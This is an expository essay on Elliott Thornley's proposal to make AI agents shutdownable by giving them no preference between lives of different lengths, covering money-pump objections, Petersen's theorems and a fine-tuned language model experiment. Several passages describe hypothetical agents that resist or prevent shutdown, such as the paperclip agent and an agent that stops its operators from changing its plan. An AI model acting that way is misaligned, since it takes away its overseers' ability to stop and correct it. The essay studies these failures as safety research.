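# Whose value is lost when an AI agent has no preference about when it is shut down

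## Agents with no preference about when they are shut down

An AI agent with a goal usually has a reason to keep running, because it can do more for the goal while it runs. That can make it hard to switch off. To address this, the philosopher Elliott Thornley has proposed training agents to have no preference about when they are shut down. Such an agent pursues its goal as well as it can in any given length of time, but chooses at random between running for a shorter time and running for a longer one.

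Thornley's critics object that agents with no preference about when they are shut down pass up value. How much that matters depends on whose value they mean. Suppose that such an agent works for a user who wants money, and it can take a short course of action, which brings her $1, or a long one, which brings her $100. It picks at random and takes the short one. The user has $99 less than she could have had. It is much less obvious that the agent has lost anything, since it did not prefer the long course. Someone could also make a different complaint, that the agent *would* have wanted the $100 if it had ever formed a preference between the two.

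Small-scale versions of these agents already exist. In *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a small language model, Llama-3.2-3B, to choose this way and gave it 1,000 text puzzles. In each puzzle, pressing a button gave the model enough time to reach the more valuable of two coins. The model pressed the button and took the better coin 436 times, and it left the button alone and took the worse coin the other 564 times. A version trained with an ordinary reward took the better coin every time.

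### The shutdown problem, and why a tie does not solve it

Thornley (2024), in *The Shutdown Problem*, describes the task as designing an agent that shuts down when someone presses a shutdown button, does not try to prevent or cause the button press, and otherwise pursues goals competently. The third requirement conflicts with the other two, and Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, restates a theorem of Thornley's that makes this conflict precise. The theorem concerns an agent that can lower, leave unchanged, or raise the probability that the button is pressed. Under six assumptions (transitive preferences, for instance, and no concern about button-tampering as such), an agent that prefers what it expects from staying on will reliably prevent the button press, and an agent that prefers what it expects from shutdown will reliably cause it. Thorstad does not dispute the proof,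 but he doubts that it tells us much about catastrophes, because an agent that has just heard people ask it to stop has new evidence that carrying on would be bad, and may also care about the request itself. This is a fair point about agents with roughly decent goals, but it is less reassuring about agents whose goals have come out wrong, which are the ones Thornley's proposal is meant to guard against.

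Building an agent to value early and late shutdown equally fails to keep it neutral about timing if its preferences are *complete*, meaning that for any two options it either prefers one or is indifferent between them. A small improvement to one option is enough to end indifference. Someone who is indifferent between two envelopes, each with three dollar bills inside, will want whichever envelope gets a fourth. Suppose that an agent with complete preferences is indifferent between the short course worth $1 and the long one worth $100, and that it prefers more money to less among long courses. If the long course is worth $101 instead, the agent prefers it to the short one and has a reason to delay shutdown. If the long course is worth only $99, the agent prefers the short one and has a reason to hasten shutdown.

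*The Shutdown Problem* shows that if such an agent prefers one long course to another, it must have a preference between any given short course and at least one of the two. A useful agent has many preferences among long courses, so it will lack a preference between a short course and a long one only in isolated cases.

### Gaps that survive a sweetener

The proposal needs a lack of preference that remains when one option is improved by a dollar. Three terms make this requirement precise. A *trajectory* is a possible life of the agent, represented as a sequence of states and actions that ends in shutdown. Its *length* is the number of timesteps before shutdown. For an agent that earns money, ⟨5, 4, shutdown⟩ is a trajectory of length 2 in which it earns $5 and then $4. A *lottery* is a probability distribution over trajectories.

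An agent has a *preferential gap* between two options when it lacks a preference between them and would still lack one after some improvement or worsening of either. In Thornley's example, a customer has no preference between pistachio and mint ice cream, but she prefers mint with chocolate chips to plain mint. If she were indifferent between pistachio and mint, she would prefer mint with chips to pistachio. If she has no preference between those two either, she has a gap between pistachio and mint. Preferences with at least one gap are *incomplete*, and people seem to have such preferences all the time. For example, someone with no preference between two careers may still have none after a small raise in one of them.

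*Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (Thornley 2025, last revised July 2026) proposes a condition called Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories, or POST. An agent satisfies POST when it has a preference between many pairs of trajectories of the same length, but no preference between any pair of different lengths. The lack of preference across lengths has to be a gap, at least where the agent prefers some trajectories to others of the same length. Adding a dollar to the long trajectory makes it better than it was, but it still differs in length from the short one, so the agent still has no preference between them. The idea departs from the theorems by giving up completeness, which is reflected in Thornley's original name for it, the Incomplete Preferences Proposal.

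### Preference as a pattern of choice

Thornley defines "preference" solely in terms of choice. An agent prefers X to Y if and only if it would deterministically choose X when it has to pick one of them. It lacks a preference if and only if it would choose stochastically, sometimes X and sometimes Y. *The Shutdown Problem* lists other things that people mean by the word, such as feeling happier at the prospect of X, representing X as more rewarding, or judging X to be better, but Thornley's definition doesn't include them.

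One attraction of the thin notion is that engineers can measure it and train for it. Cullen and colleagues score an agent by the entropy of its choices between lengths: with two lengths on offer, an even split scores 1 and a fixed choice scores 0. To produce the split they place the agent in the same situation again and again, with no memory of its earlier choices, and pay it less for repeating a length. In the *i*-th round, a coin of value *c* earns a reward of

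λ^(a − (i−1)/k) × c/m

where λ is a constant between 0 and 1, *a* counts the earlier rounds in which the agent chose this length, *k* is the number of lengths available, and *m* is the most that the agent could have collected at the length it chose. Take two lengths and λ = 0.8, the value they used for the language model. In the second round, repeating the first round's length multiplies the reward by about 0.89, and switching multiplies it by about 1.12.

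Dividing by *m* means that if the most on offer was $1 in the short life and $100 in the long one, then $1 and $100 earn the same reward, apart from that multiplier. The designers deliberately left the comparison between the two out of training.

On the behavioural notion, the agent's own standards are only its dispositions to choose. If the agent reliably takes a long life worth $100 over a long life worth $99, the first is better by its standards. If it randomises between a short life worth $1 and a long life worth $100, its standards do not rank the two, and they still would not if the long life were worth $1 million. So in a one-off choice between the two, neither option is worse by the agent's own standards.

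That success is partly a matter of definition. A language model might write in its reasoning that the $100 would be better for the user, and then in effect flip a coin. If preferences rest on judgement, the model has acted against its own preference, whereas on Thornley's notion it had no preference. Thornley's notion seems the right one for predicting whether an agent will resist shutdown, since resistance is something the agent does. But the definition is not evidence about the agent's welfare or what it "really" values. It also doesn't settle what happens over a series of choices, where critics worry about money pumps (sequences of offers that leave an agent with something it would reliably have rejected in favour of an option it gave up earlier).

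### From trajectories to lotteries

POST is a condition on trajectories, but an agent acting in the world never chooses a trajectory directly. It chooses actions, and each action gives it a lottery over trajectories. Thornley therefore extends POST to a second condition, that the agent has preferences only between *same-length lotteries*, which are lotteries that give positive probability to exactly the same lengths. The probabilities themselves can differ. For example, a lottery with a 60% chance of length 1 and a 40% chance of length 2 is same-length with one that gives those lengths 90% and 10%, but not with one that makes length 1 certain.

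Developers could train for this condition directly, by the same method, but Thornley also derives it. When two lotteries have no trajectory lengths in common, he assumes only that an agent that prefers one lottery to the other must prefer some possible trajectory of the first to some possible trajectory of the second. POST rules out preferences between trajectories of different lengths, so the agent has no preference between the lotteries.

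Lotteries that share only some lengths are harder to analyze. One example has six options whose results depend on which of three equally likely states the world is in.

| Option | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $3, length 1 | $3, length 1 | $3, length 1 |
| B | $2, length 1 | $2, length 1 | $5, length 2 |
| C | $1, length 1 | $4, length 2 | $4, length 2 |
| D | $3, length 2 | $3, length 2 | $3, length 2 |
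| E | $5, length 1 | $2, length 2 | $2, length 2 |
| F | $4, length 1 | $4, length 1 | $1, length 2 |

An agent that wants money for its user prefers A's result to B's in states 1 and 2. In state 3 the lengths differ, so it has no preference. Thornley assumes that if an agent has any preferences between lotteries that partly share lengths, it will have them in cases like this, where it prefers one lottery's result in most states and the other's in none. Such an agent would then prefer A to B. By the same reasoning, it would prefer B to C, C to D, D to E, E to F, and F to A. These preferences form a circle, which Thornley assumes competent agents avoid. So a competent agent has no preferences between lotteries that partly share lengths.

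Given a choice between A and B, the agent picks at random, even though A gives it something it prefers in two of the three states and never gives it something it disprefers. Thornley acknowledges that one might expect the agent to prefer A. The random choice matters less if, as he claims, competent agents will only ever choose between same-length lotteries once deployed.

He argues for the claim by supposing that an agent gives some length zero probability if it takes one action and positive probability if it takes another. If it takes the first action and updates by conditioning on its evidence, it can never again give that length any probability, whatever it observes, and it should be willing to bet everything it has against that length for no gain. A competent agent would avoid that position by keeping at least a small probability on every length, whatever it does. Allowing shutdown might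 mean a 99% chance that shutdown comes at timestep 1 and a 1% chance that it comes at timestep 2, and resisting might reverse those figures, but these are still same-length lotteries because both give some probability to each length.

This is a persuasive argument against probability zero, but the agent's choice depends heavily on whether the probability is zero or just very small. If resisting made early shutdown strictly impossible, and allowing it left both dates open, the agent would lack a preference between the two and might resist at random. If resisting left even a one-in-a-billion chance of early shutdown, the conditions that follow would fully determine the choice.

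### Neutrality and Maximality

Thornley calls the next condition If Lack of Preference, Against Costly Shifts. An agent that satisfies it won't give something up just to change the probabilities of outcomes between which it has no preference. Suppose an ice-cream shop gives away a free cone and spins a wheel to pick the flavour, and a customer has no preference between any of the flavours on the wheel. If the server offers to bias the spin towards a flavour of her choice for a dollar, she should keep her dollar. Thornley expects competent agents to do the same. Formally, let lottery X give X₁, X₂ and so on with probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, and let Y give Y₁, Y₂ and so on with probabilities q₁, q₂ and so on, all strictly between 0 and 1. If the agent lacks a preference between any two of the Xs, finds each Xᵢ at least as good as the matching Yᵢ, and prefers at least one Xᵢ to its counterpart,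 then it prefers X to Y, however the ps and qs differ.

Thornley gives two further reasons to expect capable agents to satisfy the condition. First, violating it would look incoherent. If a customer happily spins the wheel on Monday, when she could simply name a flavour, it makes no sense for her to bribe the server on Tuesday. Second, training should encourage agents to satisfy it. If a coffee-fetching agent chooses at random between two identical cups, its user presumably does not care which one it takes, so she will object when it spends her money bribing the barista to favour the right-hand cup.

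The argument from training is weaker than it looks when the agent is choosing between lengths of life. It treats an agent's random choice as a sign that the user has no preference. But here the user may care very much (she would rather have $100 than $1), and the agent chooses at random because its designers trained it to. Ordinary feedback from such a user would reward the agent for giving up a little to make the long life more likely. The condition would have to carry over from other cases, or developers would have to train for it deliberately.

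If the condition holds, *Neutrality* follows. Two lotteries with the same possible lengths can each be divided into parts by length. The agent lacks a preference between parts of different lengths, so it will not accept a loss to move probability between them. So if one lottery is better at some length and no worse at any other, the agent deterministically chooses it, whatever the probabilities of the lengths. In earlier work, Thornley called a similar condition Timestep Dominance.

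His main example is an agent that has gone wrong and cares only about paperclips. If it allows shutdown, it has a 90% chance of ⟨1, shutdown⟩ and a 10% chance of ⟨1, 2, shutdown⟩. If it resists, it loses the first paperclip but reverses the probabilities, with a 10% chance of ⟨0, shutdown⟩ and a 90% chance of ⟨0, 2, shutdown⟩. Resisting therefore yields 1.8 expected paperclips, compared with 1.2 for allowing shutdown. A neutral agent instead compares the options separately at each length. Allowing shutdown yields 1 paperclip rather than 0 at length 1, and 3 rather than 2 at length 2. Because allowing shutdown yields more at both lengths, the agent always allows it.

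For choices among more than two options, Thornley adds *Maximality*: the agent never chooses a lottery if it prefers another available one, and it chooses stochastically among the rest. A customer offered all three ice creams never takes plain mint, because she prefers mint with chips. She chooses at random between pistachio and mint with chips. Likewise, a neutral agent never resists shutdown if some way of allowing it would be better at one length and at least as good at the rest. Thornley thinks this condition is met in almost all situations, since resistance nearly always uses time, energy or computing power that the agent could have spent on its goal. He admits exceptions, such as a paperclip factory that stands on top of the only shutdown button.

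### The dominance objection

Thorstad compares this reasoning to a bad argument for tax evasion: the authorities will either jail you or not, and in both cases you are better off having kept the money, so you shouldn't pay. The argument ignores that paying makes jail less likely. A neutral agent likewise compares its options separately for each possible length of life and ignores how its choice changes the odds of each length. Thornley anticipates the comparison, using a similar case about paying a shady character to protect a parked car. He replies that such reasoning goes wrong only because the car's owner prefers paying and keeping an intact windscreen to not paying and finding a smashed one. A POST-agent has no corresponding preference between a longer life and a shorter one.

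The reply is correct about the agent, but it doesn't address the user's loss, because she has the preference that the agent lacks. Suppose the agent in the opening case is deployed and by default has a 99% chance of the short life worth $1 and a 1% chance of the long life worth $100. It can swap those odds for one cent, paid whichever life results. The swap would raise the user's expected takings from $1.99 to $99.00, net of the cent, but Neutrality requires the agent to refuse it.

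The general form of the dominance objection is that an agent with preferential gaps sometimes ends up with one option when it could have had a better one, so it passes up value, which a well-designed agent would not do. Which option is better depends on whose ranking is used, and there are three candidates.

The agent suffers an *own-standard loss* if it gets one option when an available plan would have given it another that it strictly prefers. It suffers a *completion-relative loss* if it could have had an option that ranks above the one it got in some completion of its preferences, meaning a ranking that keeps all its strict preferences and fills in every gap. There is a *designer's loss* if the agent could have had an option that the people who built it rank above the one it got.

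When the agent in the opening case takes the $1, designers who share the user's wish for money lose $99. Whether there is a completion-relative loss depends on the completion. A ranking by dollars alone puts the short life below the long one. Another ranking puts every short life above every long one and uses dollars only to compare lives of the same length. It preserves the agent's strict preferences equally well, and by that ranking taking the $100 would have been the mistake. The agent has lost nothing by its own standards, at least while this is the only choice it makes.

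## Value lost by the agent's own standards when outcomes are certain

Over a series of choices, a POST-agent can lose value by its own standards. It might give up a long life for a short one, then the short one for another long life that is worse than the first. It has no preference at either step, but it ends up with a life it would always have rejected in a direct choice between the two long ones.

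### Losses within one length

A *plan* specifies what the agent will choose at every point it might reach. Suppose the agent knows which trajectory each plan leads to. It then suffers an own-standard loss if and only if it ends up with trajectory X when some plan available at the start leads to a trajectory Y that it strictly prefers to X.

Under POST, X and Y must have the same length. By its own standards, a POST-agent therefore loses value only when it ends up with one life though a better life of the same length was available. Moving from a long life to a short one is never such a loss in itself, but it can be a step toward one.

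### Two swaps that lose a dollar

Suppose an agent that earns money for its user has three possible lives: a long one worth $3 (long-3), a long one worth $2 (long-2) and a short one worth $1 (short-1). The agent prefers long-3 to long-2 and has no preference between short-1 and either of them. It is on course for long-3 when it gets a chance to switch to short-1. If it switches, it can then switch again, from short-1 to long-2, and both chances come before any shutdown. Decision theorists call this a *single-souring* money pump because the agent can end up with long-2, a worse, or "soured", version of long-3.

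Suppose the agent tosses a fair coin whenever it lacks a preference, and ignores both what it has given up and what it will be able to do later. Half the time it keeps long-3. Otherwise it moves to short-1 and tosses again, so it ends with short-1 or long-2 a quarter of the time each. Ending with long-2 is an own-standard loss, because the agent could have kept long-3 without giving anything up, but ending with short-1 is not. A user who only wants dollars would count both as losses. On average she gets 75 cents less than $3, and only 25 cents of that is a loss by the agent's standards.

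One fix is for the agent to keep what it has unless it is offered something it prefers. It then declines short-1 and keeps long-3. But this policy does worse than tossing a coin in a *single-sweetening* money pump, which reverses the positions of the two long lives. The agent now starts with long-2 and can swap it for short-1, then swap short-1 for long-3. It doesn't prefer short-1 to long-2, so it declines the first swap and always ends with long-2, although two swaps would have given it long-3. The coin-tosser ends with long-2 only half the time.

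### The contract argument

In *Why Not Subagents?* (2023), John Wentworth and David Lorell use cases like the second one to argue that incomplete preferences are unstable. They retract Wentworth's earlier claim that there is nothing inherently wrong with an agent that refuses to trade in either direction between two options.

In their example, two friends have to share a pizza, and each can veto any change of topping. John's utilities for mushroom, pepperoni and anchovy are 2, 3 and 1, and David's are 1, 2 and 3. Both prefer pepperoni to mushroom, so the pair does too. But John would veto a move from mushroom to anchovy, and David would veto a move from anchovy to pepperoni, so the pair has no preference between anchovy and either of the others. If the only route from mushroom to pepperoni goes through anchovy, they are stuck with mushroom. Mushroom, pepperoni and anchovy are related in the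 same way as long-2, long-3 and short-1.

The general argument has six steps:

1. A system trades what it has for something else if and only if it prefers the new thing.
2. Its preferences are *strongly incomplete*: for some A, B and C, it prefers B to A and has no preference between C and either of them.
3. Before any trades come along, the system can bind itself to a randomised contract. With probability *p* it starts to prefer C to A, and with probability *q* it starts to prefer B to C.
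4. For some *p* and *q*, the system ends with C exactly as often as it would have done without the contract. The only change is that it sometimes ends with B where it would have ended with A.
5. A system that can get such an improvement has an incentive to take it, so strongly incomplete preferences won't last.
6. A utility function can represent any preferences that are *not* strongly incomplete.

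Step 2 is true of any useful POST-agent, since it requires only one preference between two long lives and the existence of a short one. Step 4 holds because raising *p* makes C more frequent and raising *q* makes it less frequent. If C is too frequent when both are set to 1, lowering *p* can return it to its original frequency. If it is too rare, lowering *q* can do the same. Step 6 follows from sorting the options into groups with no preferences inside a group. Without strong incompleteness, all of one group must rank above all of another, so the groups can be numbered from the bottom up.

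Suppose that the agent has an even chance of starting on long-2 or short-1, and that it is offered first a swap of long-2 for short-1 and then a swap of short-1 for long-3. An agent that follows step 1 refuses both swaps, and ends with long-2 half the time and short-1 half the time. If it instead signs a contract with *p* = 1 and *q* = ½, it always makes the first swap, which puts it on short-1 for certain, and makes the second with probability one half. It then ends with short-1 half the time and long-3 half the time. A neutral agent strictly prefers that result, because it is better at the long length and no worse at the short one. So a POST-agent that follows step 1 does have the incentive in step 5.

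Wentworth and Lorell conclude that "non-dominated strategy implies utility maximization", and that anyone who hopes to use incomplete preferences to make agents shutdownable must find a way around their argument. They present the argument as an intuitive sketch that someone else should make rigorous.

One commenter doubted that the contract removes strong incompleteness with certainty. Suppose that the agent expects one chance to swap A for C and three chances to swap C for B. To keep C's frequency level, it would set *p* = 1 and *q* = ⅓. In a world where one chance of each kind turns up, it then gets from A to B only a third of the time. The reply was that the argument requires only that some improving contract exists wherever preferences are strongly incomplete, not that this contract is the best one, because then no strongly incomplete preferences can be undominated.

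The answer seems right, and the objection overstates what goes wrong in this example. In the other two-thirds of cases, the agent ends with C. It does not prefer B to C, so it has lost nothing by its own standards. Its new preferences are also not strongly incomplete. It now prefers both B and C to A, and its remaining lack of preference between B and C works like a tie as long as these are the only three options. But if long-4 is added as an option, there is a gap between short-1 and each of long-3 and long-4, so the agent needs another contract.

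Another commenter pointed out that the contract is worthless if one of the trades never comes up, as with death, which nobody can trade their way out of. Wentworth accepted that the argument is weaker in such cases, because the system would be indifferent between its old preferences and the completed ones. Shutdown may be similar, since a POST-agent can swap a short life for a long one only while it is still running. The contract can therefore help only if the swaps come up in time.

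### Short sight and foresight

Thornley's reply, in a comment on *Why Not Subagents?*, is that the argument considers only one way of choosing with incomplete preferences, the short-sighted veto in step 1. He suggests another, which he calls the Caprice Rule. The agent rejects any sequence of trades if another available sequence leads to something it prefers, and chooses at random among the sequences that remain. (His version works with several utility functions, and one result beats another if it is at least as good on all of them and better on at least one.)

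This implies two policies. The first is that the agent never settles on an option that it disprefers to one it has already turned down. In the souring case, an agent that has given up long-3 for short-1 therefore refuses long-2. This policy doesn't stop the agent from staying on long-2 in the sweetening case, because it has not yet had the chance to turn down long-3. The second policy is that the agent never settles on an option that it disprefers to one it will be able to reach. In the sweetening case, it therefore always swaps long-2 for short-1, and then picks at random between short-1 and long-3.

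The chances of an own-standard loss under the three rules are as follows.

| How the agent chooses | Starts on long-3, can go through short-1 to long-2 | Starts on long-2, can go through short-1 to long-3 |
|---|---|---|
| Tosses a coin at every gap | 25% | 50% |
| Keeps what it has unless it prefers the offer | 0% | 100% |
| Follows the Caprice Rule | 0% | 0% |

An agent that follows the Caprice Rule gains nothing from the contract. If it starts with long-2 in the numerical example above, it makes the first swap and then chooses at random between short-1 and long-3. It ends with each half the time, as it would have under the contract, and it keeps its preferential gaps.

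The Caprice Rule requires foresight that an actual agent might lack. Thornley replies that an agent that sees the whole sequence of trades can avoid the loss without completing its preferences, while an agent that doesn't see it may well end with long-2 when it could have had long-3. The second agent is like someone who fails to buy a lottery ticket that would have won. It doesn't know what it missed, so the miss gives it no reason to change its preferences.

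The remaining case is a short-sighted agent with a foresighted designer. Wentworth and Lorell raised it themselves, because they noticed that their system is oddly far-sighted when it signs the contract and short-sighted when it trades. They suggest that the foresight might belong to a designer, to evolution or to the training algorithm. Thornley grants that training could complete an agent's preferences in this way, and says he is still working out how big an obstacle this is, but he denies that completing them always helps. Suppose there is also a short life worth $2, and the agent has to choose between long-2 and short-1. Half the time, taking long-2 means missing a later chance of long-3, and the other half, taking short-1 means missing a later chance of short-2. If the agent takes long-2 with probability *p*, its chance of an own-standard loss is 0.5*p* + 0.5(1 − *p*), which is 0.5 whatever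 *p* is. If the first situation is more common, say 60% to 40%, a designer can cut the chance of a loss to 40% by training the agent always to take short-1. To cut it further, she has to give the agent some foresight, which would let it use the Caprice Rule.

Wentworth replies that foresight isn't enough, because an agent also has to know which trades will come up, and in realistic environments it usually won't. This is a good objection to using small decision trees to model the world. But when later offers are only probable, each choice gives the agent a lottery, and whether it has lost anything depends on its preferences between lotteries. When outcomes are certain and the agent can see them, Thornley's reply seems to me to show decisively that gaps in an agent's preferences don't imply a loss by its own standards.

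### What Petersen proves

Sami Petersen (2023), in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, formalises this defence and distinguishes two ways of being safe from money pumps. An agent is *unexploitable* if its preferences never compel it to take a sure loss. It is *opportunistic* if it never takes a sure loss or misses a sure gain, even when its preferences would allow it. The coin-tosser on long-3 is unexploitable, because it could have kept what it had without going against any preference, but it isn't opportunistic.

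Petersen proves that under certainty, even a completely short-sighted agent is unexploitable if its preferences are *Suzumura consistent* and it chooses by a rule called Strong Maximality. Suzumura consistency is his only assumption about the agent's preferences, and it is weaker than transitivity. It means that no chain of options, each at least as good to the agent as the next, leads back to its starting point with a strict preference somewhere along the way. Richard Bradley proposed Strong Maximality in *A Note on Incompleteness, Transitivity and Suzumura Consistency* (2015). Under this rule, the agent first rules out every option to which it prefers another, then rules out anything it finds exactly as good as an option already ruled out, and picks freely from what is left.

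To get opportunism as well, Petersen proposes a rule that also considers the agent's earlier options. Under this rule, Dynamic Strong Maximality, a plan is acceptable if it survives Strong Maximality among the plans still open and the agent did not prefer another plan to it at an earlier point. The second condition only breaks ties among plans that meet the first, so the agent never has to choose against a preference. In the souring case, short-1 and long-2 both meet the first condition for an agent on short-1, but long-2 fails the second because the agent prefers long-3, which was open earlier.

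Decision theorists disagree about how a rational agent should handle a series of choices, so Petersen runs the test on the three standard views:

- A *naive* agent picks the best plan it can see at each point and is ready to pick again at the next. Under certainty, a naive agent that uses his rule reaches all and only the outcomes that Strong Maximality would have allowed at the start. Its earlier and later selves also agree about which plans are acceptable.
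- A *sophisticated* agent reasons backwards from the end and rules out any plan that it would later have reason to abandon. If it uses Strong Maximality without the memory, it can still miss a sure gain. With the memory, it can't.
- A *resolute* agent picks a plan at the start and sticks to it. Petersen gives no separate proof here, since an agent that sticks to an undominated plan ends with an undominated outcome by construction.

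He also proves versions of the first two results for uncertain outcomes. The theorems cover decision trees of any finite size, so they aren't limited to small trees like those in the examples.

Whether the agent loses value by its own standards depends on what it knows. If the agent on long-2 doesn't know that short-1 leads to long-3, it may stay where it is and regret it later. Petersen attributes this to the agent's ignorance, not to its incomplete preferences. An agent with complete preferences that was indifferent between long-2 and short-1 could make the same mistake.

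### Acting as if the gaps had gone

An agent that always turns down options it once rejected might gradually come to behave as if its preferences had no gaps. Petersen calls this *trammelling*. It would be important for shutdown because the agent may then act as if it preferred one shutdown time to another. There is a hint of this in the souring case. Once the agent has left long-3 for short-1, it refuses long-2 every time, just as it would if it preferred short-1 to long-2.

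To answer this, Petersen first distinguishes what an agent may choose from what it happens to choose. A hungry and thirsty mule stands five metres from a bale of hay and five metres from a bucket of water, in different directions, and can't compare the two. Once it starts walking, we can predict which it will reach, but that doesn't mean it preferred that one. Similarly, an agent that has settled on one of several acceptable plans will carry it out predictably, even though it could just as well have settled on another.

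Wentworth objected in his reply to Petersen. He said that for shutdown he cares about what the agent actually does, and that on this account the agent has just done all of its trammelling at the start. He imagined an agent that picks at random between a plan in which someone presses the shutdown button and a plan in which nobody does, and then actively stops its operators from changing the plan it picked.

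Petersen agrees that random choice between plans is not enough for shutdownability, which has to come from Thornley's further conditions. He denies that the agent's preferences are complete even at the start. Suppose the agent takes short-1 from a menu of long-3, long-2 and short-1. It doesn't prefer short-1 to long-3, since it might take long-3 if it faced the same choice again. Nor is it indifferent between them, because then it would always take short-2 from a menu of long-3, short-1 and short-2, when in fact it would still sometimes take long-3. No single complete ranking predicts its behaviour across both menus.

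Petersen also considers agents that discover new choices as they go, where appealing to the original plan doesn't help. If the new choices lead only to outcomes the agent already knew about, its choice among the originally acceptable outcomes stays arbitrary. If they lead to new outcomes, some trammelling can occur, but he proves a limit on it. The limit depends on sorting outcomes into classes so that the agent can compare any two in the same class but none across classes. However many choices the agent faces, it will still choose arbitrarily among at least as many outcomes as there are classes. The proof assumes that preference and comparability are both transitive, and it leaves out chance events. For a POST-agent that ranks all lives of equal length, each class contains the lives of one length. The agent still chooses arbitrarily among the best lives of each length, and Thornley wants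 it to have no preference between these.

The limit applies only to the best outcomes, and a gap between a mediocre long life and a good short one can disappear from the agent's behaviour. Another commenter raised this objection using the sweetening case. An agent on long-2 always swaps to short-1 because it can reach long-3 from there, so it reliably crosses from one length to another. If the agent could go dormant for a while and wake up in a better position, it might move in and out of the "shutdown" state to get a better long life. Petersen replies that both short-1 and long-3 remain acceptable at the end, so the agent has no reason to push towards either. This answers the charge that the agent has acquired a preference about length, but it doesn't show that the steps along the way are harmless, and Petersen himself says that the details of the situation matter.

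Thornley answers that trammelling can fill gaps in the agent's preferences but can't reverse a preference the agent already has. If resisting shutdown makes the outcome worse at some length and better at none, a neutral agent already prefers not to resist, and filling gaps elsewhere won't change that. Thornley also argues, tentatively, that filling a gap between a short life and a long one wouldn't give the agent a reason to give up something for the long one. For that to happen, the agent would have to face the two lives first as certain outcomes and later as possibilities alongside others. It would then have to raise the probability of some length from zero, which an agent that conditions on its evidence cannot do. If competent agents never treat any length as impossible, the choices in this section, where every length is certain, are idealisations that a deployed agent would not face.

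### Is it irrational to stick to a plan?

The defence so far lets the agent's past, or a plan it made earlier, influence what it does now. In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Johan Gustafsson (2022) thinks this is a mistake. The book uses money pumps to defend the axioms of expected utility theory, including Completeness, and has a chapter against resolute choice.

His case is easiest to see with preferences that run in a circle. Suppose an agent prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. It starts with A, swaps it for C, swaps C for B, and then pays a small fee to get A back, so it ends up with what it started with, minus the fee. A resolute agent avoids this by planning to stop at B. But at B it has to refuse a trade to A minus the fee, which it prefers to B and would accept if it had made no plan. It is hard to see why a rational agent should turn down something it prefers because of a plan that no longer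 serves it.

Thornley replies that incomplete preferences don't raise this problem. In the souring case, the agent on short-1 refuses long-2, but it has no preference between them, so its plan only settles a choice that its preferences leave open. An agent with incomplete preferences can therefore be resolute without ever choosing against a strict preference, unlike an agent with circular preferences.

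The argument for Completeness therefore needs the stronger principle that what an agent may do at a point depends only on what it can still reach from there. If an agent that has only ever had short-1 may take long-2, then so may an agent that gave up long-3 on the way. On a conventional reading of preference, this shows only that the agent *may* take a loss. Gustafsson tries to turn permission into compulsion with principles of precaution, which say roughly that an agent should avoid a situation in which it could make itself worse off if going there can't make it better off. This seems too cautious for an agent that controls its own later choices, since it can enter the situation and then choose the harmless option.

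On a behavioural reading the argument is harder to escape, because a gap means that the agent takes each option some of the time. Suppose an agent must choose between two doors. Behind the left door is a choice between long-3 and short-1, and behind the right door is a choice between long-2 and short-2. If the agent has gaps between lengths and ignores its past, it will take each option half the time behind either door. If it goes left, it ends up half the time with short-1, when it could have had short-2. If it goes right, it ends up half the time with long-2, when it could have had long-3. Foreseeing this doesn't help, because both doors carry the same risk. The agent can avoid the loss only by giving up the gaps or by letting its past affect its choices, so if it is irrational to let the past affect them, gaps are irrational too.

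But an agent can easily take its past into account. If it remembers which door it passed up, it goes left and takes long-3, or goes right and takes short-2. Whether this is rational is debatable, and the principle that only the future matters has real appeal. It is somewhat odd for two agents with the same preferences and the same options to differ, with one taking long-2 half the time and the other never taking it. Still, the agent with a history did give something up, and it loses nothing it prefers by taking that into account.

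Whether incomplete preferences are irrational hardly matters to an engineer. Thornley's *There Are No Coherence Theorems* (2023) distinguishes two claims that money-pump arguments might support: that agents are rationally *required* to have complete preferences, and that sufficiently advanced artificial agents *will* have them. The second claim needs the extra assumption that such agents won't follow a policy like never settling for something worse than an option they turned down. Being advanced doesn't prevent an agent from following such a policy. The policy saves the agent from losses and sacrifices nothing by the agent's own standards, so capable agents seem more likely than others to adopt it. A designer who wants an agent with incomplete preferences needs only for such an agent to be possible to build, even if Gustafsson would call it irrational.

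An agent that can keep gaps in its preferences may still lose them. In his exchange with Wentworth and Lorell, Thornley concedes that such an agent may be indifferent to losing its gaps. If it came to prefer long-3 to short-1, it would always choose long-3 over short-1, which it already does some of the time, and nothing in its present preferences counts against that change. So while an agent that follows the right rule has no reason to complete its preferences, it may also have no reason to stop someone else, or later training, from completing them. Thornley has suggested training the agent to want to keep its present preferences, though he says he wouldn't want to rely on this.

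## Value lost relative to one way of completing the agent's preferences

A critic can accept that an agent violates none of its preferences by taking $1 and passing up $100, and still think the agent has lost value according to some *completion* of those preferences. A completion keeps all of the agent's strict preferences and fills each gap between two options by ranking either one above the other or ranking them equally.

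### Completions when outcomes are certain

The three lives in the money pumps are long-3, long-2 and short-1. The agent prefers long-3 to long-2 and has a gap between short-1 and each of the other two. These preferences have exactly five completions.

| Completion, best first | Giving up long-3 for short-1 | Giving up long-3 for long-2 |
|---|---|---|
| short-1, long-3, long-2 | gain | loss |
| short-1 level with long-3, then long-2 | no change | loss |
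| long-3, short-1, long-2 | loss | loss |
| long-3, then short-1 level with long-2 | loss | loss |
| long-3, long-2, short-1 | loss | loss |

Trading long-3 for long-2 is a loss under all five completions, but trading it for short-1 is a loss under some and a gain under one. More generally, if an agent's preferences are transitive, it strictly prefers X to Y if and only if every completion ranks X above Y.

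Half of this is true by definition. For the other half, suppose that the agent does not strictly prefer X to Y. Add a preference for Y over X, along with everything that then follows by transitivity. This could create a circle only if the agent already preferred X to Y, and it doesn't. Edward Szpilrajn proved in 1930 that any transitive set of strict preferences without circles extends to a complete ranking, so at least one completion places Y above X. (With finitely many options this is easy to see. Put an option that nothing beats at the top, remove it, and repeat with the rest.)

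When outcomes are certain, an own-standard loss is a loss by every completion of the agent's preferences, while a completion-relative loss need only be a loss by one. If the agent is choosing between lives of two different lengths, some completion ranks the longer one higher and another ranks the shorter one higher. The agent then suffers a completion-relative loss whatever it does, so suffering one can't be a reason to choose differently. A critic who says the agent chose badly has to pick one completion and defend it.

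Counting completions won't show whether a swap is probably a mistake, because the count depends on which other lives are possible. In the table, giving up long-3 for short-1 is a loss according to three completions and a gain according to one. If long-4 and long-5 are also possible lives, there are nine completions, and the same swap is a loss according to three and a gain according to five, even though long-3 and short-1 haven't changed.

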